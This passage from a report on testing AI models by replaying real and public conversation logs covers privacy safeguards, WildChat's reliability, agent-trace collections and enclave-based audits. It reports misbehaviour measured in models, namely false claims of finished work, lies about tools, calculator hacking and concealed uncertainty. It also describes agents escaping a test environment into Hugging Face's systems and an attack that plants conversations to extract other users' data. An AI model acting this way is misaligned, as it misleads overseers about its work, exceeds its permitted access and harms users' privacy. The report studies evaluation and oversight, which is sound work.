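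Excluding temporary chats and users who opted out also distorts the result, because people plausibly use these options to hide what embarrasses or frightens them. As an invented example, suppose the excluded conversations make up 20% of traffic but include half of all conversations about self-harm. The remaining 80% contains the other half, so such conversations are 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% as common in the sample as in real use. If the model mishandles a fixed share of them, the forecast is 10 mishandled replies per 100,000 when the true rate is 16.

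A company could correct for this if it knew how common each subject was in all its traffic. An automatic counter could measure that without storing any text, though it would still have to process conversations from users who had opted out. The correction would also depend on people who opt out writing about self-harm much as everyone else does.

### What the remedies protect and what they cost

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
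|---|---|---|
| Consistent fake details | Names, addresses and passwords | Errors wherever a real detail mattered |
| Aggregate-only reporting | Conversations from the public | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| Differential privacy | Each person's effect on published numbers | Extra error, worst for rare failures |
| Testing inside the developer's systems | Conversations from outside evaluators | Independence |
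| Employee logs | Customers | A narrow group, with little freedom to refuse |
| Opt-in panels | People's right to choose | Money, and an unrepresentative sample |

Fake details are usually better than placeholders. A made-up password of the right length still gives the model a chance to misuse it, but doesn't unlock anything. The Board's opinion also lists fake names and email addresses among the measures that can reduce the risk to people. The substitutes must agree across messages, files and tool results within a session. They should differ between sessions, because otherwise one invented name could link all of a user's conversations and let clues to their identity build up. Substitution is harder when a fact affects the right answer. Moving a tenant from Leeds to Glasgow hides where they live, but Scotland has different tenancy law, so advice that was correct in the original conversation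 becomes wrong.

Williams and colleagues report only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons for their replays. This keeps the conversations from the public, but models and some staff inside the company still handle the text. It also means readers cannot check the graders' labels against the conversations.

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. A randomised calculation M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S,

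P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

A small ε means that the result would look almost the same with or without the programmer. For counts, a standard method adds random noise with a typical size of

√2 × m / ε,

where m is the most that one person can change the counts in total. Suppose ε is 1 and each person contributes one reply that can receive one label. The noise is then about 1.4. For a misbehaviour with 50 flagged replies this hardly matters, because chance already moves that count by about 7. For one with three flagged replies it is nearly as large as the variation due to chance.

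The noise grows quickly as each person contributes more replies. With ten replies from one person and two labels on each, m is 20 and the noise is about 28, far larger than a count of three. A company can avoid this by drawing one reply per person, but it would then give light users more weight than they have in real traffic. Differential privacy also protects only the test's results. Rewriting the conversations themselves under a similar guarantee is possible, but Pham and colleagues note that this requires a careful trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

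Outside evaluators can have their graders run inside the developer's systems and receive only counts, but they must then trust that the developer ran the right model on the right conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a related design for detecting misuse by business customers. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations that stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only a signal about the type of activity. A company could in principle run replays this way on business traffic that it now leaves out. But it would have to send an unreleased model's replies through a customer's storage, and nobody could read a flagged case to check whether the grader was right.

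A company can build tests from employee logs instead of customer conversations, and OpenAI used employee logs for its coding forecasts. Employees are easy to ask for consent, but they may not feel free to refuse their employer. Their sessions also contain colleagues' messages, company secrets and material sent in by customers.

An opt-in panel gives the clearest permission. A company could recruit 10,000 people, explain what a replay is, and pay them for 20 replies each, for a total of 200,000. But people who know that researchers will use their conversations may avoid the subjects where a bad answer does the most harm, and those who accept payment may differ from other users. A panel would work best as a check on the main sample, since a large gap between the two would show that one of them is misleading. The panel's conversations would still need de-identification, because members would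 also write about people who never joined.

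## Using public conversation collections when company logs are closed

A developer's logs hold the best evidence of how its model behaves in real use, but users' privacy is a good reason not to share them. Governments, academics and safety organisations therefore depend on the company they are trying to assess.

A company may keep its records closed even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from their report.

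Someone outside the company who can query a model can still run a replay by taking the prefixes from a public collection of conversations. The results are useful only if the people in that collection ask for roughly what the model's real users ask for.

### Where WildChat's conversations came from

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Users had to agree twice but didn't need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

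The conversations average about 2.5 exchanges, and only 3.7% go beyond ten. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for writing help and 6.7% with a request about code. Automatic filters flagged about a tenth of user messages as toxic. The researchers suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts.

A few heavy users can distort the collection. One prompt designed to make the chatbot write sexual stories appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how models explain their behaviour, also found large sets of near-identical automated prompts, and kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. This makes the sample more varied, but it may not be right for estimating rates, because real services also have heavy users and automated traffic.

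### Checking WildChat against private records

OpenAI could test WildChat as a substitute for company logs because it knew how its models had behaved in real use. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in ChatGPT.

The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

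Some of this error is probably chance. A behaviour that occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies would produce about 5 cases in the WildChat sample and 10 in a sample of 200,000 real replies. By OpenAI's formula for differences due to chance, the two rates could then differ by a factor of up to

exp(1.645 × √(1/5 + 1/10)) ≈ 2.5

about 90% of the time, even if WildChat were a perfect substitute. An outsider with enough computing power could reduce this noise by using more of the million conversations.

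Sheahan and Carroll's companion analysis added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. Its main error figure is higher, partly because it covers only misaligned behaviour and leaves out prohibited content.

| Analysis | Models | Categories | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 3 | All | 2.44× | |
| Williams and colleagues | 3 | Misaligned behaviour | 2.5× | 3.1× |
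| Sheahan and Carroll | 5 | Misaligned behaviour | 3.6× | 4.0× |

The first two rows are nearly the same, so the choice of categories explains little of the gap between 2.44× and 3.6×. Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences from the paper to the additional models. If every model counts equally and nothing else changed, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged about 5× or 6×. This is odd, because those models are closer in time to WildChat than the other three. Their larger errors also suggest that an outsider shouldn't assume an error of 2.44× for a model that nobody has checked.

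Individual estimates can be much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so with an estimate of 20 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220. The estimates are accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but not to show that a model meets a strict safety limit.

The last column matters because companies seldom show outsiders a model's raw reasoning. Without the reasoning, the average was only slightly worse, and in the three-model analysis the difference could easily be due to chance. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

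OpenAI also ran the WildChat prefixes through the same complete safety system as its real traffic, which most outsiders can't do. An outsider who uses the API might test the model without ChatGPT's instructions, tools or filters, which would add an error that the table doesn't include.

WildChat prefixes reproduced one failure specific to a new model. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on these prefixes as in real use, even though people wrote the messages at least 18 months before the model's release. An outsider with early access could therefore have found this problem without private logs.

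Public prefixes may become less useful as models train on them. Zhao and colleagues promoted WildChat as training material and used it to train a version of Llama 2. A candidate model may therefore have seen a prefix with its original reply. It might repeat that reply or recognise the conversation as part of a well-known research collection.

### Where the substitute breaks down

Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories most connected with agent work:

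- false claims of completed work
- promises to continue working in the background
- fabricated facts
- lies about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealed uncertainty

They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This can't be on the same scale as the average error of 3.6×. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×, so errors 37 times larger must average at least 37×. These six are among eight categories of misaligned behaviour, whose average error would therefore be at least

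(6 × 37 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 28×.

A few enormous ratios probably account for most of the 37. If the rate estimated from WildChat is 1 in 100,000 and the real rate is 300 in 100,000, that forecast is off by 300×. The six categories also did significantly worse on the binomial score, which handles rare events better, so the weakness is real. But the 37 is a poor guide to the size of error to expect.

WildChat may be an even poorer guide to long agent sessions, because the real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where far fewer conversations involve agent work than in Codex. WildChat has nothing like turn 31 of the invoice session, where the model has a repository to edit and tests to run. A low rate of false completion claims in WildChat is therefore weak evidence that a coding agent will rarely make them after dozens of tool calls.

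### Fifteen models from four companies

AI companies don't share private conversations with their competitors, so a public collection is one of the few ways to test different companies' models on the same realistic prompts. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 prompts from one such collection, WildChat, to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. They then had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They didn't give it OpenAI's list of categories, because companies differ on what counts as misaligned.

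They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic conversations that try to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the eleven models that appeared in both sets, the rankings had a correlation of 0.97, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

This is surprising because Petri tests for behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, whereas many WildChat users just want help with a story. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat measures more than it appears to. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much. The agreement would then show that both tests measure general quality, and neither ranking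 would be a good measure of rare, dangerous behaviour.

Release dates might also explain some of the agreement. Scores from both methods followed a similar trend over time. If newer models usually do better on both tests, the rankings will match even when the tests measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would help separate these explanations.

Another concern is that an OpenAI model judged OpenAI models and may favour the kinds of answers they give. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it could be "marking its own homework". They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this mainly shows that two related judges agree. The match with Petri is better evidence against strong favouritism, though it covers only 11 of the models. A judge from another company would be a more direct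 check.

The prompts could favour OpenAI too, because every earlier reply in WildChat came from one of its models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour, avoids those replies by using only the first message of each conversation, though tests built this way can't show what happens later in a conversation. It also labels problems using replies from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, so that it doesn't target only ChatGPT's weaknesses.

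### Newer collections and recorded agents

WildChat has grown since OpenAI's test. *WildChat 4.8M Full* has about 4.74 million conversations up to the end of July 2025, including 122,921 with reasoning models. The version available without an application omits conversations flagged as toxic and has about 3.2 million. A tester who used this version to measure prohibited content would miss about a third of the conversations, including many of those most likely to provoke such content.

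Even the larger version consists of chats. *Would this change your answer?* adds public transcripts with tools or system prompts, which make up about 9% of its pool. This gives a model some tools to use. The researchers chose that percentage, so it doesn't estimate how often people use tools.

Coding collections are closer to real agent work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat collection with chat histories that developers exported to GitHub using the SpecStory tool. *Trace2Eval* (2026) turns traces from an online coding agent into a benchmark.

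| Collection | Contents | Main drawback for replay tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, from Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions from developers who opted in | Mostly early adopters |
| SpecStory histories, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | 14,789 sessions, September 2024 to April 2026 | Exported transcripts, not the original model requests |
| AgentLogs, from Richards and colleagues | 635,886 runs, May 2025 to September 2026 | Nearly all from GitHub's Copilot agent |
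| TraceLab, from Zhu and colleagues | About 4,300 sessions from 43 developers | No prompts, tool inputs or agent output |
| *Trace2Eval* | 129 tasks selected from 20,000 traces | Selected partly to distinguish strong agents from weak ones |

SWE-chat and AgentLogs, the two largest sources of replayable sessions, suit different tests. SWE-chat averages about 13 user prompts per session, so it can supply a prefix in which a developer has already corrected the agent several times. Its sessions are also linked to the code developers saved, which should help a tester restore the project. AgentLogs has fewer than two runs per task but dozens of tool calls per run on average, so it is better for testing one long stretch of independent work. Richards and colleagues included failed runs in AgentLogs, and they argue that SWE-chat favours successful ones because developers have to save their work to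 the project.

Unlike SWE-chat's developers, those in AgentLogs didn't opt in. Richards and colleagues collected logs already visible in public GitHub projects. Both collections leave out private company code, where an agent may have access to customer records or payment systems.

Volunteers may provide more sessions. Since April 2026, developers have been able to upload sessions from Claude Code, Codex and another agent, Pi, directly to Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026). Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* invites donations from openly licensed projects and removes usernames and passwords on the developer's computer before upload. People will presumably donate sessions they don't mind strangers reading, so these collections may miss the most sensitive work.

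Sheahan and Carroll urge AI companies to check public collections against private records, as OpenAI did with WildChat. For coding agents, this would mean replaying SWE-chat or AgentLogs and comparing the results with real use of a product such as Codex. Without that comparison, an outsider can find bad behaviour in these sessions but can't say how closely its rate matches the rate in real use.

### Tests on logs that the tester can't read

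Companies can also let outsiders ask questions about private conversations without reading them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and software grouped the answers. The researchers saw only a description of each group and its share of the conversations.

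This keeps the text private but makes mistakes hard to notice. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic, which has less casual and creative use. An outsider who develops a grader on WildChat and then runs it on private logs could have the same problem.

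The wording of a question can also lead Claude to report failures that didn't happen. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude has to criticise every conversation, it will find a fault in each one, so questions need a "nothing notable" option. Anthropic left out business and API customers, and removed or edited categories covering roughly 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, mostly because the categories described ways around its safeguards. An outside privacy team spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

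*CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack on this system, questions whether the audit settles the matter. It argues that someone could plant conversations designed to draw out other users' information, and that wider access for researchers gives people more reason to try. Anthropic considers this impractical, partly because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which dates a study will cover.

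The pilot studied past conversations and didn't replay them with a new model. If a company ran an outsider's grader on replays and returned only the counts, the outsider would have to trust that the company had run the replays correctly.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested a way to reduce that trust. They used a secure enclave, which encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, which both sides check before sending anything. One side supplies the model and the other supplies the test, and the evaluator receives only overall scores. The researchers used the enclave to run private safety prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but they didn't use any user logs.

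For a replay, the company would supply the model and the logs, and the outsider would supply the grader. The company couldn't train its model to satisfy a grader it had never seen, and the outsider couldn't read the conversations. Agent sessions would be harder to replay because the enclave blocks outside connections, so any simulated tools would have to run inside it.

The enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers' independence from Google.

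The fingerprint also can't show that the company supplied a fair sample of its logs. A company could leave out its most embarrassing conversations and then run exactly the agreed software on the rest. An outsider could partly check for this by having ordinary conversations with the product beforehand and counting how many appear in the sample. If the company draws one conversation in 400, about 10 of 4,000 planted conversations should appear, and finding none would be suspicious. But the company would have to permit this check, which uses the same planting technique that *CLIOPATRA* warns about.

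For the risk assessment described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. Companies decide who gets this kind of access, but an evaluator who has it could ask how a company selected its logs, which no enclave can establish.
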